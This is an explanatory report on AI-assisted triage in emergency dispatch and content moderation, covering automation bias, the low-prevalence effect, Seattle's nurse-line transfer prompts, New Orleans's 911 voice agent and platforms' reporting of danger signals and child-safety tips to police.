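In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews to see how researchers measure fatigue. Ten reviews reported override rates, three reported whether overrides were appropriate, and one gave a working definition of fatigue. Ray and colleagues suggest that fatigue should make override rates similar for every type of alert, and that a high rate for one type points to misjudgement or poor design. They propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses from an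 earlier baseline, but nobody has yet validated this measure. A dispatch service that wanted to try it would need to record how staff respond from the day the alerts go live, before fatigue builds up.

Swedish dispatchers followed the model far more often than doctors follow drug alerts, and the timing of the advice may be one reason. The dispatchers asked for a comparison when a decision was due, while a drug alert typically interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a prescription. The Swedish figure also covers only cases in which the dispatcher chose to request a comparison. During the trial, 12,650 eligible patients waited more than half an hour, but the comparisons involved only 4,207 patients, partly because dispatchers had to exclude some cases, such as those in which a patient's location decided the matter.

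### Why people miss rare emergencies

People also miss a larger share of urgent cases when those cases are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and usually study it with images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

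The effect appears in experts doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that about 1% of the images they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one session that they knew was a study, and missed 12% on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed the first time. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but radiologists would presumably try harder with what they believed were real patients.

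The experiments suggest that people demand more evidence before they report a rare target. Researchers distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from other cases, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion became much stricter (a standardised difference of 1.80, where 0.8 usually counts as large), while sensitivity barely changed. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests publication bias, so the true average is probably lower.

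Some shift is rational. Under the cost rule, a person should report a target when the evidence is stronger than a certain ratio. Let L be how many times more likely the evidence is if the case is urgent than if it isn't, and p the base rate. The rule is then:

report when L > ((1 − p) / p) × (C_FP / C_FN)

If half of calls are emergencies and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, any evidence in favour of an emergency is enough, because the likelihood ratio only has to exceed 1. If 1% of calls are emergencies, it has to exceed 99. If a miss is also 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio falls back to 1. People who become stricter because emergencies are rare, without giving enough weight to the harm of a miss, make the same mistake as a classifier with a 50% threshold.

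Feedback makes the shift larger. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, people who learned after every image whether they had been right became stricter than those who received no feedback. Most of the time, they learned that nothing was there. In some tasks without feedback, people drift in the opposite direction and start counting milder cases as targets. Dispatchers and moderators rarely learn the outcome of each case right away, so the effect on them may be smaller than in the laboratory.

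A filter changes how often its readers meet an emergency. In the flood example, 0.5% of all messages were urgent, compared with 8% of the flagged messages and 0.05% of the unflagged ones (5 of 9,505). The reader of the flagged pile should therefore become more willing to recognise an emergency. For someone who later works through the unflagged pile, urgent messages are far rarer than in most experiments, which mainly tested base rates between 2% and 5%. That reader may well miss some of the five urgent messages even after reading them.

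There is less evidence from dispatch, since a conversation differs from an image. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which dispatchers who had taken more than four cardiac arrest calls in six years recognised arrests better. When arrests are rare, dispatchers get less practice and their expectations also change, and the study can't separate the two effects. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that the effect has been hard to reduce in most attempts, and that it occurs in airport screeners and drivers as well as radiologists.

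### Automation bias

Alerts should help people find rare targets by telling them where to look, but incorrect alerts also influence people. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. In triage, errors of commission mostly cause over-triage, and errors of omission cause under-triage.

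*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a test of commission errors by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from right ones.

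*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, measured readers' accuracy before and after they saw the AI's advice, which helps isolate the harm from wrong advice. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those figures hold, the advice helps on balance whenever it is right more than 26% of the time (4.8 ÷ 18.2). For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the threshold is about 42%. Wrong advice is therefore a poor reason to reject a tool that is usually right, though the patients harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

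Omission errors depend partly on what the screen shows for unflagged cases. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 students search mammograms, 10% of which showed cancer, using computer messages that were right 67% of the time. Some students saw a message only when the software suspected cancer, while others also saw "cancer absent" or "cancer not likely" on the remaining images. Students missed more cancers when every image carried a message, but false alarms did not differ.

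For a dispatch screen, this suggests marking suspected emergencies and leaving other calls unlabeled. A green "not urgent" label would encourage staff to stop checking calls where the classifier may have missed an emergency. The students were novices who saw one image at a time, so a service would still have to test the display with its own staff.

The timing of the advice matters too. In experiments reported in Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed fewer cancers, and raised no more false alarms, when they searched the image before seeing the computer's marks. When seeing the marks was optional, few participants chose to. An ambulance service could let the nurse finish an assessment before showing the score, and that assessment would also provide the baseline for interpreting overrides. The Copenhagen alert could not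 be delayed in this way, because most of its possible benefit lay in acting sooner.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

In the Swedish trial, dispatchers' overrides made decisions worse on average. The sickest patient went first in 68.3% of situations, but would have gone first in an estimated 72.2% if dispatchers had always followed the model. Dispatchers overrode it in 19.1% of situations, about 126 in all, and these account for the whole 3.9-point difference. In those situations, the dispatcher's choice was right about 20 percentage points less often than the model's (3.9 ÷ 0.191).

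The weaknesses of this estimate mostly favour the model. Spangler and colleagues calculated it after the trial, and dispatchers had already removed cases in which they knew something decisive that the model did not, such as that a patient was lying outdoors in the cold. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about overrides based on such knowledge. The order of arrival may also distort the comparison, because when a dispatcher overrode the model, the patient the model had chosen waited longer and had their vital signs taken later. If that patient got worse while waiting, the override looks like a mistake even if the patients were equally ill when the dispatcher chose.

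People can also protect the public from faulty software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where call workers used a risk score to decide which reports to investigate. The tool sometimes displayed miscalculated scores. Workers did not always follow it, and their freedom to override it reduced the effect of the errors. However, they had done the job before the tool arrived, and newer workers who have always relied on a score may be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

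Researchers can compare staff with the software only if they know what would have happened under both choices. In the Swedish trial this was fairly easy because both patients normally got an ambulance and had their vital signs taken. On a hotline, nobody investigates the reports that workers set aside. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, deals with this by sorting cases into four groups. When staff and algorithm agree, the observed outcome is also the outcome under an algorithm-only system. When staff investigated a case that the algorithm would have dropped, the researchers assume that dropping it would have made no difference to the child, an assumption that favours the algorithm. When staff dropped a case that the algorithm would have investigated, the result depends on estimates of how much an investigation helps.

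The same gap affects any service that diverts calls or stops reading low-ranked messages. Its records show how staff did only on the cases they handled, so comparing staff with the software on those cases alone gives a distorted result. If staff still do better under an assumption that favours the software, that finding doesn't depend on the assumption being true.

### Dividing the cases between model and person

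Models and dispatchers may each be better at different cases. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe a Swedish test on recordings of 851 cardiac arrest calls. A model recognised 52 arrests (6%) that dispatchers had missed, and dispatchers recognised 38 (4%) that the model missed. Responding whenever either one suspected an arrest would therefore have raised the share of arrests caught by 6 percentage points over the dispatchers alone, but it would also have produced both sets of false alarms. Responding only when both suspected an arrest would have lowered the share by 4 points.

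Learning to defer is a family of methods that train software to decide which cases it should handle and which should go to a person. For a given case x, let m(x) be the probability that the model is right and h(x) the probability that the person is right. The basic rule is:

defer to the person when h(x) > m(x) + c

where c is the cost of the person's time, expressed on the same scale. When staff can take only k cases, they should get the k cases with the largest difference h(x) − m(x), provided it is positive. This resembles reading the top k messages, except that the ranking reflects how much a person would add instead of how urgent the case looks.

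A simpler rule uses only the model's confidence, letting the model decide when it is high and a person decide otherwise. This can fail when a case is hard for both. Suppose the model is 60% likely to be right about one call and 80% about another, while a dispatcher is 55% likely to be right about the first and 90% about the second. A rule that defers all cases below 70% would give the first call to the dispatcher and the second to the model, so each call would go to whichever is less likely to be right. Learning to defer, which also accounts for the dispatcher's accuracy, would swap them, but it needs examples of staff decisions as well as outcomes, preferably from staff who had not seen the model's advice.

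Calls with a language barrier may be hard for both the model and the dispatcher. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found that among the cardiac arrests Copenhagen's model missed, 23% involved a language barrier, 28% a caller who described normal breathing and 31% a caller who reported a different condition. Dispatchers also recognise fewer arrests when there is a language barrier, and they often mistake a dying patient's gasping for normal breathing. Passing a call with a language barrier to a dispatcher when the model's confidence is low may not help much unless an interpreter joins the call.

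Spangler and colleagues tested the confidence rule on their own data. The model's choice was the sickest patient in 78.5% of situations marked red for high confidence and 67.4% of those marked orange for low confidence. But dispatchers followed its advice almost equally often in both, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the model's choice applied automatically in red situations and the dispatcher's choice stood in orange ones. The sickest patient would go first 71.8% of the time, almost as often as under full compliance (72.2%).

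| | Model's choice right | Dispatcher's final choice right (implied) | Share of situations (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence (red) | 78.5% | about 70% | about 43% |
| Low confidence (orange) | 67.4% | about 67% | about 57% |

Overriding the model lowered performance by about 8 points when the model was confident, but by almost nothing when it was unsure. The 8-point figure is imprecise because it is based on roughly 50 overrides.

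The dispatchers in this analysis had already seen the orange marking on the uncertain cases, and they followed it four times out of five. Their 67% therefore mostly reflects the model's choices and doesn't show that they are as good as the model. If the software gave no advice in these cases, the result might be closer to the 62.5% that dispatchers reached alone, or better if hiding the advice made them examine the patients more carefully. A further trial would have to compare the two displays directly.

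Automating the cases where the classifier is confident removes the person who might notice that the data are wrong, and laws on human oversight may not allow it. A service could instead let dispatchers decide but require them to give a reason before overriding a confident recommendation. This adds work in the cases where overrides did the most harm. It could also make dispatchers too ready to accept the classifier's advice (automation bias), so the service would need to check the reasons and outcomes afterwards.

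Dispatchers could also use the software as a second reader. Patterson and Kunar describe this arrangement in breast screening, where a case goes to another person only when the AI and the first reader disagree. In Copenhagen, the model flagged 5,847 calls, while the dispatchers' recall and precision imply that they suspected a cardiac arrest in about 1,540. Under this arrangement, at least 4,300 calls would have gone to another person, or about nine of the roughly 350 analysed each day. A supervisor could handle that number, but would have to join each live call within seconds.

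The original dispatcher could instead treat an alert as a prompt to check the patient's breathing again. Services in France and Singapore have callers place a hand on the patient's abdomen and count the time between breaths, and in studies of this method, dispatchers recognised 61% to 93% of arrests. If a dispatcher did this after each alert, most of the model's false alarms would lead to seconds of extra questioning instead of an unnecessary ambulance. The Copenhagen trial did not test this use of the alert, because its dispatchers had to either ignore the alert or send the full response at once.

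## Sending emergency callers to a nurse line or a voice agent

If the software ranks a caller too low in a queue, the caller still gets the normal response, but later. A service that diverts callers gives them a different response, such as a nurse's advice, a text message or a prompt to hang up. The harm from a mistake then depends on what the alternative can do for the caller and how easily the caller can get back to the emergency line.

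### Seattle's nurse line

Since December 2023, software from Corti has analysed every medical 911 call in Seattle in real time. Corti is the Danish company whose cardiac arrest model the Copenhagen trial tested. When a call looks suitable for a nurse line, the software displays a message suggesting a transfer. Dispatchers decide whether to transfer the call, and the fire department does not penalise them for ignoring the message. The Seattle Times made this public in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), after the department had used the prompts for two and a half years.

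The nurse line opened in February 2022, before the prompts were introduced. American Medical Response (AMR), Seattle's ambulance contractor, manages it from a call centre in Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. At the launch, the Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to be able to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year.

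The city changed AMR's contract at the same time. Until then, ambulances had to reach 911 patients within an hour, according to EMS1, and AMR could face penalties for delays. The new terms exempted nurse-ordered ambulances from both the time limit and tracking. Beekman reported in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that most transferred callers still go to hospital by ambulance, so the exemption covers many people. Lisa Herbold, who chaired the council's public safety committee in 2022, supported the nurse line without knowing this.

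Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 that year and ended up on the nurse line. She called back several times but waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance, and she later died. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she never received care. Both denied the allegations. Nobody knows exactly when Hogan died, and the defendants' lawyers argued that too little evidence showed the delay killed her. AMR settled the suit in summer 2026, before a jury trial planned for September.

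Hogan's call came before the live prompts began, so they played no part in it. Some accounts make this unclear. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes a wrongful death lawsuit to the software. In Corti's marketing, its chief executive has written that AI has given Seattle's dispatchers real-time support since 2019, but the department says it first used the AI only to check completed calls.

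The case still matters for the prompts because the contract terms that allowed a 10-hour wait are still in force. If a dispatcher transfers a caller by mistake today, that caller could wait just as long. The city doesn't collect the data that would show how unusual Hogan's wait was.

These terms also affect how many callers a city should transfer. The cost rule for flagging messages works for transfers too. Let p be the probability that a caller needs an ambulance promptly, H the harm of transferring such a caller, and B the benefit to other patients of transferring someone who doesn't need one promptly. The rule is then:

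transfer when p < B / (B + H)

If H is 50 times B in a city that limits the wait for nurse-ordered ambulances, that city should transfer only callers with a probability below about 2%. If H is 500 times B in a city with no limit, the cutoff should be about 0.2%. A city that removes its limit should therefore transfer fewer callers, but Seattle removed its limit and later added software that increased transfers.

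Some other cities still have time limits for these ambulances or automatically upgrade a delayed response. In nearby Snohomish County, which uses a nurse line from AMR's parent company, dispatchers have a list of about 60 kinds of incident suitable for transfer, according to The Daily Herald's *In new program, nurses help 911 callers who don't need an ambulance*. The nurses also contact callers the next day, which would catch a worsening infection but would be too late for a heart attack.

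### What the 32% increase means

In a 2024 Corti news release, the Seattle department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in transfers. A department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32% in May 2026, and Corti said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

The increase could be good or bad for patients. Dispatchers may have been forgetting to use the nurse line for callers it suited, in which case the prompts corrected over-triage. But dispatchers would previously have kept the extra callers, so their conditions may be closer to the border between minor and serious. Suppose the line received 6,000 callers a year before the prompts, and 1% of them, or 60 people, needed urgent help. A 32% increase adds 1,920 callers, and if 3% of those need urgent help, that is 58 more people. The number of misdirected emergencies would nearly double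 while transfers rose by about a third.

If the 32% increase is in the number of transfers rather than the share of calls transferred, part of it may be due to growth in calls and not to the software. KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) quotes the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, on a "rapidly rising call load".

Sayre had hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but they still transferred callers at different rates. An increase in transfers doesn't necessarily narrow such differences. If one dispatcher transfers 5% of callers and another 15%, and both then transfer 32% more, the rates become 6.6% and 19.8%. The gap grows from 10 to about 13 points, and a caller's chance of an ordinary ambulance still depends on who answers. Sayre nevertheless concluded that the system had been validated and proposed using it for more serious calls, although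 neither the increase nor the remaining differences show whether the right callers went to the nurses.

The department's main defence is that dispatchers make every decision. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, called its approach conservative, and Corti said its role is to support clinical judgement, not override it. This is a safeguard, since a dispatcher who hears that a caller is short of breath can ignore the message. But in the Swedish trial, dispatchers switched to the model's choice in about 58% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

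Automation bias is more serious in Seattle because it leads to under-triage when software suggests that a call is minor. A Seattle dispatcher who wrongly trusts a prompt withholds an ambulance that would otherwise have gone. In Copenhagen, the software warned of emergencies, so a dispatcher who wrongly trusted an alert over-triaged the call and sent an ambulance that nobody needed.

In May 2026 the department had no measures to share of how the software affected patients. Corti's AI also checks far more completed calls than staff could review, but it checks whether dispatchers asked the right questions, not what happened to the patient. Officials told the council in September that the University of Washington was evaluating the program, without giving details. A convincing evaluation would hide the prompts in a random share of calls, as the Copenhagen and Swedish trials did. It would compare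 how often patients in each group called 911 again, needed an urgent ambulance or died.

### The reviews Seattle skipped

Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice, but the city never reviewed Corti's software. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer who directs a technology law clinic at the University of Washington, told Beekman that he did not see how the software could avoid a review. The department also did not tell callers about the software or mention it on its website.

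Telling callers about the software would have helped them after a mistake, because a patient who doesn't know there was a prompt can't ask whether it was wrong. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the same university, argued that a person wrongly sent out of the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. Callers still could not have avoided the software, because someone with a medical emergency has no other number to call.

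In 2019, a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the department that experimenting with AI on medical calls would pose equity risks, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). Her recommendations, which included planning to share details with the public, apparently led to almost no action. In her memo, she warned of bias based on accents, disabilities and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026).

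The warning fits how the software works, since Scoggins told the council that a caller's words, pace and tone can trigger a message. Someone who has a strong accent or a speech impairment, or who tends to stay calm, might sound less ill than they are, although no published figures show whether this happens in Seattle. The memo predates the city's current rules. The City of Seattle's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program* now commits the city to evaluating systems for discrimination and continuing to check their accuracy, as far as possible. The local news site The Urbanist reported that the city's AI policy requires employees to assess effects on racial equity before they use AI in a new way.

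Experts interviewed about the memo want Seattle to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. If transfers then returned to their earlier level, they would fall by about a quarter (0.32 ÷ 1.32), and more ambulances would go to people with minor problems. Switching the prompts off for a random half of calls would halve both effects and produce the data for the evaluation. But the other half of callers would still be exposed to any errors the software makes, which is hard to justify unless the department also watches for harm and restores a time limit on the ambulances.

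The council has focused on that time limit. In September 2026, Bob Kettle, who chairs its public safety committee, questioned fire officials about the nurse line and the software. Scoggins replied that tracking these calls is up to AMR because they are "now out of our system" (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). Kettle wants the city to track the waits and consider a standard for them. AMR would have to agree, because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025, and Scoggins said the department had not yet asked.

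The department has promised to be open about its use of AI from now on and says it is putting a planned note-taking tool for firefighters through the full city process. Corti says it doesn't own Seattle's data and isn't allowed to use the calls to train models for other customers. The mayor's office is working on a framework that would also reassess uses of AI the city has already approved.

### A voice agent at crash scenes in New Orleans

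New Orleans uses a voice agent on the 911 line itself to help with the many calls that one crash can prompt. The city's 911 centre already handles more than a thousand emergency calls a day. According to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), the agent answers only if someone has already reported a crash, the centre has notified responders, all operators are busy, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash.

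The agent tells callers that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human operator. If the caller says "yes", the agent says that the centre knows about the accident. It asks callers to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and says that otherwise they may hang up.

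An early newspaper report gave the impression that AI would replace people on the city's 911 line. The agency that runs the centre called the report "highly inaccurate" and said it had used the tool for two years on a very narrow category of calls (Poltorak, 2026, *911 gets an AI assist*).

A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares, or 18 football pitches, so it can easily contain homes and shops where someone else needs help. If 1,000 calls a day come evenly from about 440 square kilometres of city, there are 30 crashes a day, the tool covers each site for an hour, and all operators are busy a tenth of the time, then roughly 13 people a year with a separate emergency would reach the agent. The real number could be several times higher, because calls and crashes both cluster in busy places and at busy hours.

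Most of those people would get through. A woman whose husband has collapsed in a nearby shop would say "no" or start describing the collapse, and either answer would send her back to the queue for a human operator. If she returns to her original place, the few seconds the question takes matter little, because all operators were busy and she would have been waiting anyway. A caller who can't speak also goes to a person, because silence doesn't count as a "yes".

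A second crash is harder for the agent to separate from the first. Suppose a car hits the end of the traffic jam 150 metres behind the original collision. The agent asks a witness about "the accident", and the witness, who may not recognise the street names, says "yes". The witness is told that the centre is aware and hangs up. Nobody sends an ambulance to the second crash unless another caller reports it or nearby crews notice it.

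New information about the first crash can be lost in the same way. A driver who sees smoke or a trapped passenger should stay on the line, but cannot know what earlier callers reported and may assume the centre already knows. A frightened caller may also say "yes" before hearing the whole question.

Tyler warns that such agents may misunderstand strong accents. Most speech recognition failures are harmless here, because an answer that the software can't interpret goes to a person. The dangerous failure is hearing a "yes" that the caller didn't say, and a one-syllable answer contains little sound for the software to interpret. "Ne", for example, means "no" in Serbian and "yes" in Korean.

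The centre records these calls and logs their details, so once the rush is over, staff could phone back people who hung up. They could also change the question to ask whether the caller can see anyone hurt, or more than one crash, which would take a few seconds and catch many of the cases in which "yes" is the wrong answer. Even without these changes, the rules limit the harm because they use the caller's location and answer, and don't require software to judge how ill anyone is. If one in 20 of the 13 callers hung up by mistake, the centre would lose one such caller about every year and a half.

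### Voice agents on non-emergency lines

People who phone a non-emergency line have decided that their problem can wait, so fewer of them need urgent help than 911 callers do. But some misjudge their condition or don't want to bother 911, and others get worse during the call. A safe voice agent has to recognise those callers and pass them quickly to someone who can send help.

Arlington County, Virginia, spent about 30 days recording why people phoned its non-emergency line before automating any answers, and many of the reasons were routine. In 2022 the centre processed 24,097 calls about fire alarms and 19,318 about towed or repossessed cars, and these took up three hours of each shift. The first automated answer went live after a violent windstorm, when callers were reporting fallen trees, power cuts and broken traffic lights. According to Kane, the centre received 22,167 fewer administrative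 calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022.

Arlington relies mostly on callers to recognise their own emergencies and either dial 911 or opt out of the automated help. Callers who opt out join the non-emergency queue, so someone with chest pain who asks for a person may wait behind people asking about towed cars. Kane describes no separate check for dangerous words and gives no rate of missed emergencies. Arlington projects that it will divert 103,928 calls a year. If one in 1,000 were an emergency, that would be about 104 emergencies a year, and at one in 10,000 it would be about 10. Someone would have to check the diverted calls to find out which figure is closer.

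Snohomish County's agent, Ava, also ranks callers by urgency. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* reports that, according to Ava's developer, Aurelian, waits on non-emergency lines can often reach 40 minutes nationwide. Aurelian says the product began with a hair salon owner who gave up waiting on such a line and dialled 911 about a traffic problem. Long waits on non-emergency lines can therefore add calls to 911.

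Without a voice agent, someone who phones the wrong line with a real emergency might wait many minutes before anyone asks what is wrong. An agent that answers at once and recognises the emergency could get that person help sooner, as long as it moves them to the front of the 911 queue. Recognising the emergency achieves little if the agent only returns the caller to the ordinary line.

Emergency detection on such a line can tolerate many false alarms. Suppose that 100,000 people call in a year and 200 of them have an emergency. At a strict threshold, a detector with 90% recall and 97% specificity would transfer 180 of the 200 to staff along with 2,994 other callers, or about nine calls a day. At a looser threshold, it might reach 99% recall and 80% specificity, missing 2 emergencies instead of 20. Staff would then take about 55 calls a day, and the agent would still handle about 80% of all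 calls. Each additional emergency caught adds about 940 calls, or 47 hours of staff time at three minutes per call. Many services would accept that when missing the emergency may mean a death, but fewer would accept it for a caller who would redial 911 a minute later.

Arlington has also been developing a bot that talks with callers in their own languages and answers questions using the county's public web pages. That would help people who struggle with English, but the bot would have to recognise an emergency in each of those languages. It might answer routine questions in Amharic and still miss a caller's description of a stroke.

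### Shorter waits for everyone else

Diversion mostly benefits the callers who aren't diverted, because they wait less for an ambulance. When Scoggins defended Seattle's nurse line, he said that the department has "only so many units to go out the door". Queueing formulas support his point. For a single ambulance whose jobs last an hour on average, with exponentially distributed times, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) hours, where ρ is the load. At 90% load, that is 9 hours. Removing a tenth of the jobs lowers the load to 81% and the wait to 4.3 hours.

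Seattle's nurse line removes fewer jobs than that, because most transferred callers still need a ride. The table assumes that the service transfers 10% of callers and that 60% of those go to hospital by ambulance.

| Arrangement | Average wait, other patients | Average wait, nurse-ordered ambulances |
|---|---|---|
| No nurse line | 9.0 hours | none ordered |
| Nurse line, ambulances go in order of request | 6.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
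| Nurse line, nurse-ordered ambulances go last | 4.5 hours | 33 hours |

A city has many ambulances, so real waits are far shorter, but the nurse line's patients would still wait about seven times as long as the others under the last arrangement. A contractor that faces penalties only for delays to the other patients has a reason to move towards that arrangement. Most patients at the back of the queue have minor problems and can wait, but the few whom a dispatcher or nurse misjudged wait with them.

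A time limit on nurse-ordered ambulances would give up some, but not all, of the benefit. Even if the contractor treated both groups alike, everyone in the example would wait 6.4 hours instead of 9. More ambulances would shorten waits without diverting anyone. The firefighters' union wants the city to spend more on its own ambulance service. A 2024 law lets the fire department bill patients for basic ambulance rides, which could pay for part of the increase.

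## Which danger signals platforms pass to police and crisis workers

When a post or chatbot conversation shows that someone is in danger, that person, unlike a 911 caller, often hasn't asked anyone for help. They may be a child in a photograph or the target of a plan that someone else is typing. Police and crisis workers learn of such cases only if the company's software detects them, its reviewers look in time, and its rules call for reporting them.

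### How platforms order the review queue

Meta's review queue depends on severity, spread and the likelihood of a violation, but the company doesn't say how it weighs them. One natural way to combine them is to estimate the harm that a delay would allow:

priority = p × (d + h × v)

Here p is the probability that the classifier is right about the post, v is the number of people likely to see it before a reviewer does, and h is the harm done per view. The last term, d, is the harm to a person in danger, which doesn't depend on audience size. Suppose three posts are waiting, and d is 1,000 units of harm for the one about a suicide and zero for the other two.

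| Post | p | Expected views | Priority without d | Priority with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old video of a street fight | 90% | 50,000 | 45 | 45 |
| Scam advert | 60% | 100,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Hint at suicide | 20% | 60 | 0.01 | 200 |

The fight video and the suicide post each do one unit of harm per thousand views, and the advert does half a unit. A queue that counts only the audience puts the suicide post last, with less than a thousandth of the others' priority. With d included, the post comes first, and it would still rank above the fight video if the classifier's estimate for it were only 5%. A large d also moves every false alarm about suicide to the front, so a platform that sets it high needs enough reviewers to check them.

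The formula fails if p measures the wrong thing. A post saying "I can't do this any more" breaks no rule, so a classifier trained to find violations will score it near zero, even if the writer is in great danger. A platform that wants to catch such posts needs a separate model for danger. Chatbots depend on such a model even more, because a private conversation has no audience, so its priority depends only on p and d.

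### When a case leaves the platform

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a ChatGPT conversation can lead to a police referral. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known files to flag accounts and conversations. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material in context and can dismiss the flag, act against the account or escalate the case. Investigators assess escalated cases against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

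Every step loses some real cases. If the classifier catches 90% of them, reviewers escalate 80% of those and investigators refer 70% of what they receive, the police hear of about half (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Improving the classifier to catch every real case would raise that to 56%, while getting investigators to refer every real case they receive would raise it to 72%.

Meta alerts emergency services when it thinks someone is at imminent risk, so they can check on the person. Police can also contact Meta first. In a letter to Senate Judiciary Committee chair Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) reported over 9,000 emergency requests from American authorities in 2024, which it resolved in 67 minutes on average.

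Companies set their own thresholds for reporting most dangers. The main exception is child sexual exploitation, which American law requires them to report once they become aware of it. OpenAI made 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. By comparison, it made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence in the third quarter.

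### Too many reports about children

Platforms send child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that collects them through its CyberTipline and passes them to police. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, 13.8 million of them from Meta. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million in 2025, and Meta's share fell from about two thirds to about half. Members of the public sent 170,193 of the 2025 reports, and about 5,700 came from victims.

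NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports in 2025 as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. That is one report in 400, or about 145 of 58,000 reports a day. Because urgent cases are so rare, even small error rates in what companies send can bury them, as false alarms did in the flood example.

Amazon's AI division sent the CyberTipline about 1.1 million reports of possible abuse images in data gathered for training AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* reports that Amazon's staff later reviewed them and found that 99.6% were false positives and 4,376 were real. Without the false positives, the CyberTipline's total for 2025 would be about 20.2 million, slightly below the 2024 figure, which may also include false positives.

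A report can also be correct but useless to police. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises what NCMEC told Congress about eight companies. Only 4% of reports from Grindr, a dating app, contained a location, down from 35% the year before. More than 90% of the reports from xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, were at first unusable because they contained too little information about the user. Of the Snapchat reports that police gave feedback on, they called over 80% unusable, though officers may be more likely to comment on bad reports than on good ones.

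Even if a classifier is right about every image, police have nobody to look for if the report doesn't identify anyone, and precision doesn't measure this problem. As Grassley (2026) pointed out in a letter to NCMEC, the law requires companies to report but doesn't say what a report must contain.

#### Meta's tips

In February 2026, the Guardian reported testimony that many of Meta's tips were "junk". NCMEC's complaints to Congress help explain this description. NCMEC found quality problems in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports about online enticement and child sex trafficking, many of which police could not pursue. (Online enticement means communicating with someone believed to be a child in order to commit a sexual offence or abduction.) Meta also sent duplicates, violent content unrelated to children, and false positives from software that guesses whether users who claim to be adults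 are minors.

In a May letter to Grassley, Meta disputes parts of this and accepts others. It says the duplicates came from an expansion of scanning on Instagram in mid-2025 and that it has fixed them. It attributes the violent content to a fault in how it bundled files. Meta also says that it has used the age software for years, and that it now marks reports in which the software contradicts the user's stated age and nothing in the conversation resolves the conflict.

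Meta attributes much of the rest to the REPORT Act of 2024, which extended the duty to report abuse images to cover online enticement and child sex trafficking. In 2025, NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of enticement, up 158%, and reports of trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC regards the trafficking figures as a more realistic picture of a crime that companies used to leave out, so part of the rise comes from companies reporting a larger share of cases.

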